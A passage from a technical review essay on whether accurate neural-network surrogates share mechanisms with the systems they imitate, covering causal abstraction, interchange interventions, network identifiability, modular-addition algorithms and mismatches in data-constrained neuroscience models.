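Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens arrive, and $d$ is the current position. $T^{|z_s}$ is the table of moves given token $z_s$, and $T$ is the table when the token is unknown. Each earlier token makes a separate correction to $\pi$ that fades with distance. The result is a fractal that differs from the fractal of the belief states, and the hidden layer after attention converts the first into the second. A recurrent network that updated its beliefs one token at a time would have no such intermediate fractal, so the two networks could share their belief states and still differ in the steps that produce them.

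The same states also appear in language models not trained on such data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear functions explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with another one, the models' predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift.

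These results need some caution because Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and for most of these, sequences with little or no structure also gave surprisingly high scores. The effect of replacing a belief might also come entirely from the part of it that determines the next token. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a model trained on more realistic text, with eight hidden states arranged in a ring, represented the belief states. But a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, without learning how one leads to another, scored only about 0.08 lower in variance explained.

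The experiments support the idea that good predictors of the same process tend to share a state, but they do not show that a predictor shares its source's mechanism. The source is always in one hidden state, while the network represents probabilities over the possible states. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. A recurrent surrogate for the layer 5 cell would be a better place to look for a shared state than the seven-layer network, because it could not store all of its recent input and would have to retain whatever affects future spikes.

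### When the function determines the weights

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, studied layered networks that use the *hyperbolic tangent*, or tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. He proved that if two such networks meet certain conditions and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output. The units in a hidden layer can be reordered, and, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the signs of a unit's constant and of every weight into and out of it can be reversed.

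Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the proof, which treats the input $t$ as a complex number. The curve they use, $\tanh(z/2)$, goes to infinity at $z = \pm\pi i, \pm 3\pi i$ and so on. A first-layer unit with weight $w$ and constant $\theta$ therefore goes to infinity at

$$t = \frac{(2m+1)\pi i - \theta}{w} \qquad \text{for every integer } m$$

The spacing of these points gives the size of $w$, and their position then gives $\theta$, up to the sign change. In the next layer, infinitely many such points crowd around each point from the layer below. The number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers in the network, and the pattern at each level gives the weights.

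The conditions exclude networks whose weights could cancel or merge. Every weight and constant must be nonzero, and the constants within a layer must differ in absolute value. The ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not equal a fraction with a small denominator. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost certainly meet these conditions. But *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) points out that networks in practice often have missing connections or constants of zero. A convolutional network like the neuron's surrogate also reuses the same weights at different times.

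Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, later extended the result to tanh networks with much more general wiring. They also showed why the choice of curve matters. Suppose each unit instead uses the clipped line $\rho(t)$, which is 0 below $t=0$, equal to $t$ between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. Then

$$\rho(t) = \tfrac12\rho(2t) + \tfrac12\rho(2t-1)$$

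so two units can replace one without changing the output at all. Repeating the replacement gives infinitely many networks with different numbers of units and exactly the same behaviour.

Vlačić and Bölcskei note that networks can differ in more ways if they need to agree only on a finite sample. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves that a suitable finite set of inputs can still determine a tanh network that meets certain conditions, provided the outputs are exact. The requirement of exact outputs is harder to relax. When the outputs are rounded, there is a limit on how quickly extra samples can help recover even the function the network computes. The lower bound on the worst-case root-mean-square error halves when the number of samples quadruples, and this rate holds up to a number of samples that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

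A surrogate rarely meets these requirements, even when its target is another neural network, because training produces only approximate agreement and most modern networks use activation functions other than tanh. The theorem does not apply directly to the layer 5 cell, because the cell is not a tanh network.

### Modular addition

Even when no theorem applies, researchers may overlook an abstraction that two networks share. One example involves networks trained on *modular addition*, which gives the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $n$. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer trained on this task and found that it places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the two angles. Others later named this the "clock" algorithm.

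Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that averaged the two points instead, an algorithm they called "pizza". If the points are at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their average is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big)\,\Big(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\; \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

The clock's result depends only on the sum of the angles, but the length of this average also depends on their difference. The clock and the averaging method seemed to be different algorithms, and both could occur in the same network.

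McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to find a number from its remainders, because each remainder narrows down the candidates. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

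The networks do something similar with waves. Each unit responds to its inputs in a wave of some whole-number frequency $f$, and is active only for a group of answers that lie close together on that wave. McCracken and colleagues call the group an *approximate coset*. With 13 possible answers and a frequency of 5, the closest neighbours of an answer $c$ are $c+8$ and $c-8$, because 5 × 8 is one more than a multiple of 13. The network adds up the evidence from $m$ different frequencies to give each possible answer $k$ a score:

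$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(k-a-b)}{n}\Big)$$

All the waves peak together at the correct answer. With 13 possible answers and one wave of frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.89. Adding a wave of frequency 5 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and lowers the highest wrong score to 0.69. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a clear separation grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

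The researchers tested the account on clock networks, pizza networks and plain layered networks with up to four layers. In the first layer, simple waves described nearly all the units well. When the researchers replaced units with the fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. The later layers of transformers required a more complicated mixture of waves. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, as predicted, except in plain networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs, which learned about $n/2$ frequencies. The researchers could not explain this difference.

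This shared description includes an intermediate variable for each frequency, and anyone can run its formula on new numbers. It is therefore more detailed than a description of inputs and outputs alone, but looser than the match that Cao and Yamins require. Two networks may learn different frequencies, and waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all possible sums, so a linear function could not translate one network's waves into the other's. Such networks would share a kind of step and a way of combining the results, but not the same intermediate values.

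Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had earlier proposed a common algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations, but Dashiell Stander and colleagues found that networks trained on permutations worked differently. McCracken and colleagues unified the modular addition networks by changing what counted as the same step. The mathematics of that task was already well understood, and the networks were small, with every weight available. Nobody has searched the seven-layer network and the layer 5 cell nearly as thoroughly, so the lack of a known shared abstraction is weak evidence that none exists.

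## Testing for correspondence by intervention

McCracken and colleagues checked their account of modular addition partly by replacing a network's units with fitted waves. Altering a system can settle questions that recording it leaves open. In the three-bit example, a researcher who could only record the counting network's hidden units might report a partial match with $s$. Changing those units would test whether the output responds as it should to a change in the supposed $s$.

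### Intervening and abstracting in either order

The theory behind such tests is *causal abstraction*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the detailed system and its simple description as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from some of the others. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves the other rules in place.

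Let $L$ be the detailed model and $H$ the simple one. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ is the set of values that all the variables of $L$ take after the intervention. On the left, researchers intervene on the detailed system and then translate the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model. Both routes have to end in the same place.

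The deeper of the two three-bit networks, which computes $x_1 \oplus x_2$ in its first layer, fits this definition. The simple model consists of the three inputs, $s$ and the output $y$. The map $\tau$ computes $s$ as $u_1 - u_2$ and does not use the second layer. Setting $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$ in the network then corresponds to setting $s = 1$ in the simple model. If $x_3$ is 1, both output 0.

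In the simplest kind of abstraction, each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own group of variables in the detailed model, and these groups do not overlap. Researchers can then change one variable of the simple model without changing the others.

Cao and Yamins's diagram for V4 and IT compares states that arise when a brain and a network run normally. Causal abstraction also covers states that researchers impose, so it comes closer to meeting Craver's requirement that an explanation let people work out what would happen if something inside the system changed.

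### Swapping values between two inputs

The definition does not specify which interventions to try. Forcing a hidden unit to 50 reveals little if the unit never exceeds 1 in normal use. Researchers therefore usually take the new value from another input, in an *interchange intervention*. They run the system on a *source* input and note the variable's value. Then they run the system on a *base* input while holding the variable at that value, and record the output.

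They do the same to the simple model and compare. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base–source pairs for which the two outputs agree. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b;c) = A(b;c)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $N(b;c)$ is the network's output on base $b$ with the value from source $c$ put in, and $A(b;c)$ is the same for the simple model. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

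With 001 as the base and 100 as the source, we swap the value of $s$. In the deeper network, this means swapping both $u_1$ and $u_2$. The counting network has no obvious place for $s$, so we may swap any of its hidden units.

| | Target $(s, x_3)$ | Deeper network $(u_1,u_2,u_3)$ | Counting network $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 001 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
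| Base after the swap | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Output before the swap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after the swap | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swap changes the target's output from 1 to 0, and the deeper network's output changes with it. In the counting network, the two inputs produce the same hidden state, so swapping hidden units between them cannot change the output, and the network fails the test.

The deeper network agrees with the target on all 64 possible pairs. The counting network agrees on 32 with no units swapped, because the source has the same $s$ as the base in half the pairs. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_3$ together, the best choice of units, raises this only to 34. Three inputs share the hidden state (1, 0, 0) and three others share (1, 1, 0), but inputs with the same hidden state often require different outputs after a swap. Any rule for combining the two hidden states could therefore be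 right for at most 40 pairs.

In trained networks, a variable rarely has units of its own. Researchers then swap a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of units. If $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the hidden states for the base and the source, and $r$ is a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h_b + r\,\big(r \cdot (h_c - h_b)\big)$$

In the deeper network, $s$ lies along $r = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. For the pair in the table, the swap gives $h' = (0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the network again outputs 0. No input produces this hidden state, because the units normally take only the values 0 and 1. That doesn't affect the output here, since the second layer depends only on $u_1 - u_2 + u_3$, but it might in a larger network. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues have warned that swapping the component along a direction can change the output through pathways that are inactive in normal use. *Distributed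 alignment search* finds suitable directions by gradient descent, adjusting them until the network's outputs after each swap match the simple model's.

Pîslar and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, without error. They tested each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only the total remained by layer 11. In between, $X+Y$ scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to $Z$ while it processes $Y$. But the score for $X+Y$ was not perfect at any of these layers, so no single order of addition describes what the network does.

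The total, $X+Y+Z$, scored perfectly at every layer, but this is uninformative because the total is the output, and a description with no other inner variable is always faithful. This description corresponds to the single box in Cao and Yamins's argument. An interchange test can give a perfect score to an empty description, so researchers have to consider how much structure a description has as well as how well it scores. Pîslar and colleagues measured the trade-off between the two. They let the description vary with the input, so that for some inputs the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first and for others it has no known inner step, and counted how many inputs they could explain at each level of accuracy.

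### With a free choice of map, almost anything fits

The counting network fails under any translation, but most networks are harder to rule out. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two circuits. Each takes two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if the bits match within both pairs or within neither. One circuit computes whether the first pair match, giving $B_1$, then whether the second pair match, giving $B_2$, and outputs 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. The other computes the answer, $D_2$, from all four bits in one step. It also records in $D_1$ whether the first pair match, but never uses $D_1$.

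$D_1$ and $D_2$ determine what $B_2$ would have been, since it is 1 exactly when they agree. The two circuits' states therefore translate into each other, and under this translation the one-step circuit counts as carrying out the two-step algorithm. To set $B_1$ to 0 in the one-step circuit, however, an experimenter has to replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that compares the last two bits, which adds a comparison the circuit never made separately.

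Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. Under five assumptions, a network has a perfect alignment with every algorithm that solves the same task:

- One can number the possible inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
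- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Their proof constructs a map that rewrites each layer's hidden state as a list of numbers. Because there are far more real numbers than inputs, each number on the list can identify the input by itself. Researchers can then label any of these numbers with the value of any variable in the algorithm. A swap will produce combinations of numbers that no single input produces. The map assigns each of these combinations to a hidden state that the network never normally enters and that happens to lead to the output the algorithm requires. Whoever builds the map has to know the algorithm's answer in advance, so a perfect score is not evidence about how the network works.

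The theorem does not apply to the counting network, because 001 and 100 share a hidden state, which violates the second assumption. But replacing the network's sharp thresholds with steep S-curves and giving the three bits very slightly different weights would make all eight inputs produce different hidden states. The theorem would then apply, and some map would align the network perfectly with the XOR target, even though the network would still count the 1s and its rounded outputs would be the same.

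Most real networks resemble this modified version. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding, and they found no collisions in the small networks they trained. The surrogate of the layer 5 cell probably keeps nearly all its inputs distinct too. If so, an unrestricted search could align it with almost any small diagram that reproduces its outputs, including one with separate variables for the tuft and the basal dendrites. Finding such an alignment would therefore not be evidence against Cao and Yamins.

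A map that exists in theory may still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, and fitted maps of increasing complexity. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of where the network stores the two comparisons. With flexible maps, made from reversible neural networks, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network. However, an algorithm that only copies the first object before computing the answer scored near 50% with all maps. The researchers think their maps were too small to find the alignment.

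The next experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met at the café, and Ben gave the keys to", where the right answer is Anna. The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, while models with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with *untrained* models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave almost perfect alignment scores from the start.

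The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they cannot do the task. The maps must have learned to do it for them. Their accuracy was low on names that were not in the fitting data, which suggests that they had memorised what to do with particular names. A map that described a real variable in the model should also have worked for new names.

### Many explanations for one small network

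Even under much stricter translation rules, one network can fit many descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of the units and connections that still give the right answers after everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that every gate's value followed correctly from the gates before it. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

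Next they started from algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange test. They tried two of the 56 possible formulas for building XOR from simpler gates. Both passed, and together the two formulas fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

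Some of these numbers are less alarming than they look. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, and a network with spare units has many places to put it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise the researchers added, so few swaps could expose a wrong explanation. The three-bit networks show how much a few more inputs can help. The deeper network passes every test for $s = x_1 \oplus x_2$, but it fails for an algorithm that computes $x_2 \oplus x_3$ first, because it has the same hidden state for 010 and 100, which differ in $x_2 \oplus x_3$.

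Still, the two algorithms that passed in the XOR network take different steps, and the tests could not distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters, since any explanation that passes may be enough for people who only want to predict and control a network. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also found that preferring the simplest explanation would still leave more than one.

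The more descriptions a surrogate fits, the more likely it is that one of them also fits its target. A match that researchers find by searching through thousands of candidate descriptions is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than one they predicted from what they knew about the target.

### Restricting the map

The usual response is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence suggests that this works. In an earlier study of the task with two pairs of objects, Atticus Geiger and colleagues found no separate groups of units that represented the two comparisons, but rotating the hidden state was enough to reveal the comparisons. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the flexible maps scored well throughout.

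Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Some networks also store information non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks encoded a symbol's position by the size, rather than the direction, of its contribution to the hidden state. Researchers would miss such variables if they allowed only linear maps, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow between these extremes, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

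Cao and Yamins's transform similarity is one such way, because it bases the restriction on measured differences between systems of the same kind. It requires several examples of the target.

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem differently. They hold that a system carries out a computation only if the computation is, after some translation, a causal abstraction of the system. When the aim is only to explain one fixed relation between inputs and outputs, they are inclined to say that meeting this condition is also enough, even for the one-step circuit. The translation is strange, but it identifies interventions that control the circuit predictably.

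Geiger and colleagues then consider adding requirements about representation. On one account, a part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can sometimes be wrong. They point out that these conditions don't exclude strange translations, because the one-step circuit meets all three. An intervention can put the circuit into a state that "misrepresents" the first pair as different, and the output changes accordingly.

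In their view, generalisation counts against the one-step circuit. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation by first comparing the shapes within each pair. The child could also handle pairs of arrows once they could tell whether two arrows point the same way, because the rest of the procedure would stay the same. We would have no reason to expect this of a device that went straight from four shapes to an answer. Researchers who attribute the two-step algorithm to a system are therefore predicting how it will behave on inputs they have not tried. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a language model would behave on altered versions of its task.

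This reply seems the most useful because it gives researchers something to test. They can fit a map on one kind of input, keep it fixed, and check whether the swaps still have the right effects on another kind. The Pythia maps failed such a test when the names changed. For the neuron, they could fit a map between the network and the cell using random spikes, then test it on spikes that arrive in regular sequences along a dendrite.

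### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests start from a candidate algorithm, and for most systems nobody knows which candidates to try. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two networks work alike without describing how either works. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

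To apply it, they make variants of each network by changing parts that have no effect on how it does the task. They then check whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the first than to a variant of the second, and repeat the check with the roles reversed. Closeness here means how well a linear function can translate between the hidden states. If the two networks work in the same way, each check should come out "yes" about half the time. If they work differently, it should nearly always come out "yes". With $n$ rounds of two checks and $S$ answers of "yes", the score is

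$$1 - \left|\frac{S}{n} - 1\right|$$

so it is 1 if half of the answers are "yes" and 0 if all of them are.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same method had high scores. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting methods scored 0.01. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone could hardly have distinguished them.

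Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use one circuit for this and that Pythia models use another. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between families. Sun and Toneva are not sure why two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

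The method still depends on the choice of map, since it measures closeness with linear functions. Researchers also need to know which parts of each network are irrelevant before they can make the variants. But the method replaces the absolute question of whether two systems are similar enough with a comparison. For the neuron, researchers might test whether a layer 5 cell is closer to other layer 5 cells than to the networks that imitate them.

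### Training a surrogate on interventions

Researchers can also use causal abstraction to make better surrogates. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, did this for a simulated epidemic. Each person in the simulation occupies one cell of a square grid and is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with $k$ infected neighbours catches the disease in the next time step with probability

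$$p = 1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of catching it from one neighbour. Infected people recover at random, and recovered people become susceptible again at random. A lockdown sets $\alpha$ to 0 for a few time steps.

The surrogates predict only how many people are in each of the three groups, so the map $\tau$ counts people and discards their positions. Dyer and colleagues fixed this map in advance and trained a small neural network to supply $\omega$, which translates the simulation's rates into the surrogate's. No surrogate this simple can match the simulation exactly, so they minimised the average mismatch over a range of interventions:

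$$\text{abstraction error} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[d\big(\tau(P_i),\, P'_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big]$$

$P_i$ and $P'_{\omega(i)}$ are the probabilities of different outcomes in the simulation and the surrogate after the intervention, and $d$ measures how far apart they are.

They tried three kinds of surrogate: a recurrent network, the standard differential equations for epidemics, and a combination of the two. They trained each one on two sets of runs. In the first set, the infection rate and other settings varied between runs but stayed constant within each run. The second set also included runs with lockdowns. The table gives the mean squared errors on new runs, all on the same scale.

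| Surrogate | New runs, some with lockdowns: trained without lockdowns | New runs, some with lockdowns: trained with lockdowns | New runs, no lockdowns: trained without lockdowns | New runs, no lockdowns: trained with lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 49.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Equations and recurrent network | 18.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Equations alone | 22.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 18.4 |

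When trained without lockdowns, the recurrent network had the second-lowest error on ordinary runs but by far the highest when some test runs included lockdowns. Testing it only on ordinary runs would not have revealed this problem. In one example, the combined surrogate predicted that a lockdown would briefly increase infections and then make almost no difference, but the lockdown worked in the simulation. After training on runs with lockdowns, the same surrogate predicted the effect correctly.

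Including lockdowns made predictions of ordinary runs worse, though Dyer and colleagues call the loss minor. The error rose by about 40% for the two surrogates with a recurrent network. It rose more than fourfold for the equations alone, probably because they have too few adjustable parameters to fit runs both with and without lockdowns.

A low average error also does not guarantee a good prediction for any particular intervention. The published version of *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* gives an upper limit on how often large errors can occur, but the limit is loose because it depends on a quantity that stays above zero even for a perfect surrogate whenever the simulation is random.

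These surrogates reproduce the simulation's count of people in each group and the effect of changing the infection rate, which makes them real and useful causal abstractions. But nobody matched the hidden units of the recurrent network to anything in the simulation, and the training did not require them to match. Researchers could treat the layer 5 cell in the same way, by giving the network the strength of the NMDA conductance as an extra input and training it on cells with different strengths. The network might then predict the effect of removing the receptors, which the original surrogate cannot do, without having any part that corresponds to a dendrite.

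## Accurate networks compared with known mechanisms

Dyer and colleagues could compare their surrogates with the true epidemic because they had the simulation's code. To find out how often an accurate network also has the right mechanism, other researchers have trained networks on targets they already understand, such as a simulated circuit or a planet's orbit, and then examined what the networks learned.

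### A memory mechanism that was not there

Neuroscientists often fit a recurrent network to recordings from a brain area and then study the network in place of the brain. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this practice on simulated circuits in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024). They called each circuit the *teacher* and the network fitted to some of its neurons the *student*.

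The first two teachers both add up an input over time, as an animal might add up evidence before a decision. Their activity follows

$$\tau \frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + bu$$

Here $z$ lists the activity of all the neurons, $u$ is the input, $b$ sets how strongly the input reaches each neuron, and $J$ contains the connection strengths between neurons. Without connections, activity fades with time constant $\tau$. A pattern of activity that feeds back onto itself with strength $\lambda$ fades more slowly, with time constant $\tau/|1-\lambda|$, which is $50\tau$ when $\lambda = 0.98$.

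One teacher is a *line attractor*. It has a single pattern with $\lambda = 1$, which never fades, so the input moves the activity along a line and the activity stays where the input leaves it. The other is a *feedforward chain*, in which each pattern excites the next and none excites itself. Every $\lambda$ is 0, so each pattern fades quickly, but the network retains a signal for roughly $D\tau$, the time it takes to pass through $D$ patterns.

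The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each teacher circuit and fitted a model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. In both, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Neuroscientists have taken a ratio above 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor, so the method found one in both circuits, although the chain does not have one.

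Five variables cannot imitate a long chain, because a chain of five holds a signal for only about $5\tau$. The only other way to get a long memory is feedback. Qian and colleagues worked out exactly what happens in a very long chain driven by random noise, when researchers record only the neurons at its end. With three recorded neurons, the best-fitting connections approach

$$\hat J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

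Each row lists the inputs to one neuron. The first two rows correctly show neuron 1 receiving input from neuron 2, and neuron 2 from neuron 3. In the third row, neuron 3 excites itself, whereas in the teacher it receives input from the unrecorded neuron 4. Far along a chain, neighbouring neurons have almost the same activity, so neuron 3's own activity closely approximates the missing input. But this self-excitation gives $\lambda = 1$, which makes the student a line attractor.

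When the teacher was a line attractor, the student recovered it from the same 5% of neurons. Qian and colleagues also proved that this way of fitting never overestimates the longest time constant of a linear circuit with symmetric connections, where any two neurons affect each other equally. But the method found a line attractor for both teachers, so its correct result for one is weak evidence that it can identify the mechanism.

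The problem also occurred with nonlinear teachers. The researchers recorded 5% or 10% of the neurons and tried four fitting methods, all of which produced the wrong dynamics. Some students had a rhythm that would continue forever, which the teacher lacked. Giving the student extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem.

The conditions were otherwise favourable, because each student neuron followed the same equation as a teacher neuron and the input was either known exactly or random. Real recordings have neither advantage. However, Qian and colleagues chose circuits in which they expected this error, so their results do not show how many of the line attractors reported in real brains are false. One candidate is in the hypothalamus, where Aditya Nair and colleagues used a fitted model to identify a line attractor that encodes an aggressive state.

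Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the neurons directly. In a line attractor, a push along the line should last equally long wherever the activity is, but in a chain, a push near the end should disappear within a few $\tau$. They cite one such experiment on the motor cortex of monkeys, by Daniel O'Shea, Lea Duncker and colleagues. Fitted models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict how the activity would respond, but models whose connections could act through only a few patterns captured how quickly it recovered.

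### Perturbations and wiring diagrams

Simulated circuits allow a stricter version of this test, because researchers know what each disturbance should do. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes two such circuits. Each has two areas, A and B, and its response on each trial is a hit or a miss. In the first circuit, B has no connections back to A, so switching B off cannot change the share of hits. In the second, switching B off lowers the share by 3%. But in a standard recurrent network fitted to the circuits' activity, switching B off turned every trial into a hit. A network with built-in biological constraints came closer to the true effects.

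In a simulated zebrafish circuit, one group of neurons, called lPT, depends on input from another, called ePT. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports that a model given no information about the wiring largely missed this input and relied instead on false connections within lPT. Like Qian and colleagues' student network, it replaced an outside input with feedback.

The researchers gave a second model a mask that specified which ePT neurons connect to which lPT neurons, but not how strongly. This model recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and the pattern of their strengths. When the researchers pushed the circuit to the limit of its activity and let it settle, the second model followed the true circuit closely, while the first oscillated and settled at the wrong speed.

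For a real brain, such a mask would come from a *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the fruit fly in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, networks constrained by the connectome of the fly's visual system accurately predict neural responses in dozens of experimental conditions.

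However, a map of connections is often not enough to determine a network's activity. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem with teacher and student networks that share the same wiring. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theory: a fixed wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity over time, but recording a small share of the neurons can identify the correct one.

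Suppose a connectome shows that a single neuron excites itself with strength 0.5, but nobody knows how strongly the cell responds to a given input. If its response equals its input, its activity fades with a time constant of $2\tau$. If its response is 1.9 times its input, the feedback strength is 0.95 and the time constant is $20\tau$. The wiring is the same in both cases, but one recording of the neuron would distinguish them.

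*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examines whether models trained on current and voltage can recover the hidden states and dynamics of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and concludes that recovering the states does not prove that a model has the right mechanism. For example, a model could contain a variable that follows Hodgkin and Huxley's $n$ in every recording and still have the wrong rule for how $n$ changes.

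### Scores that favour the wrong architecture

Researchers usually compare many candidate deep networks with the visual system to decide which is most like the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether the standard scores can be used to identify the right network. They replaced the brain with a known network and included the same architecture among the candidates, usually trained from different random starting weights. A reliable score should rank that candidate first.

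The researchers used six networks: three convolutional ones (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent one (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information across all parts of an image. All had learned to classify the same photographs. The researchers ran 3,200 images of synthetic objects through the networks and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, far more than the few hundred neurons in typical recordings. They then fitted linear functions to predict each target's responses from each candidate network's, as neuroscientists do to predict responses in monkey brains.

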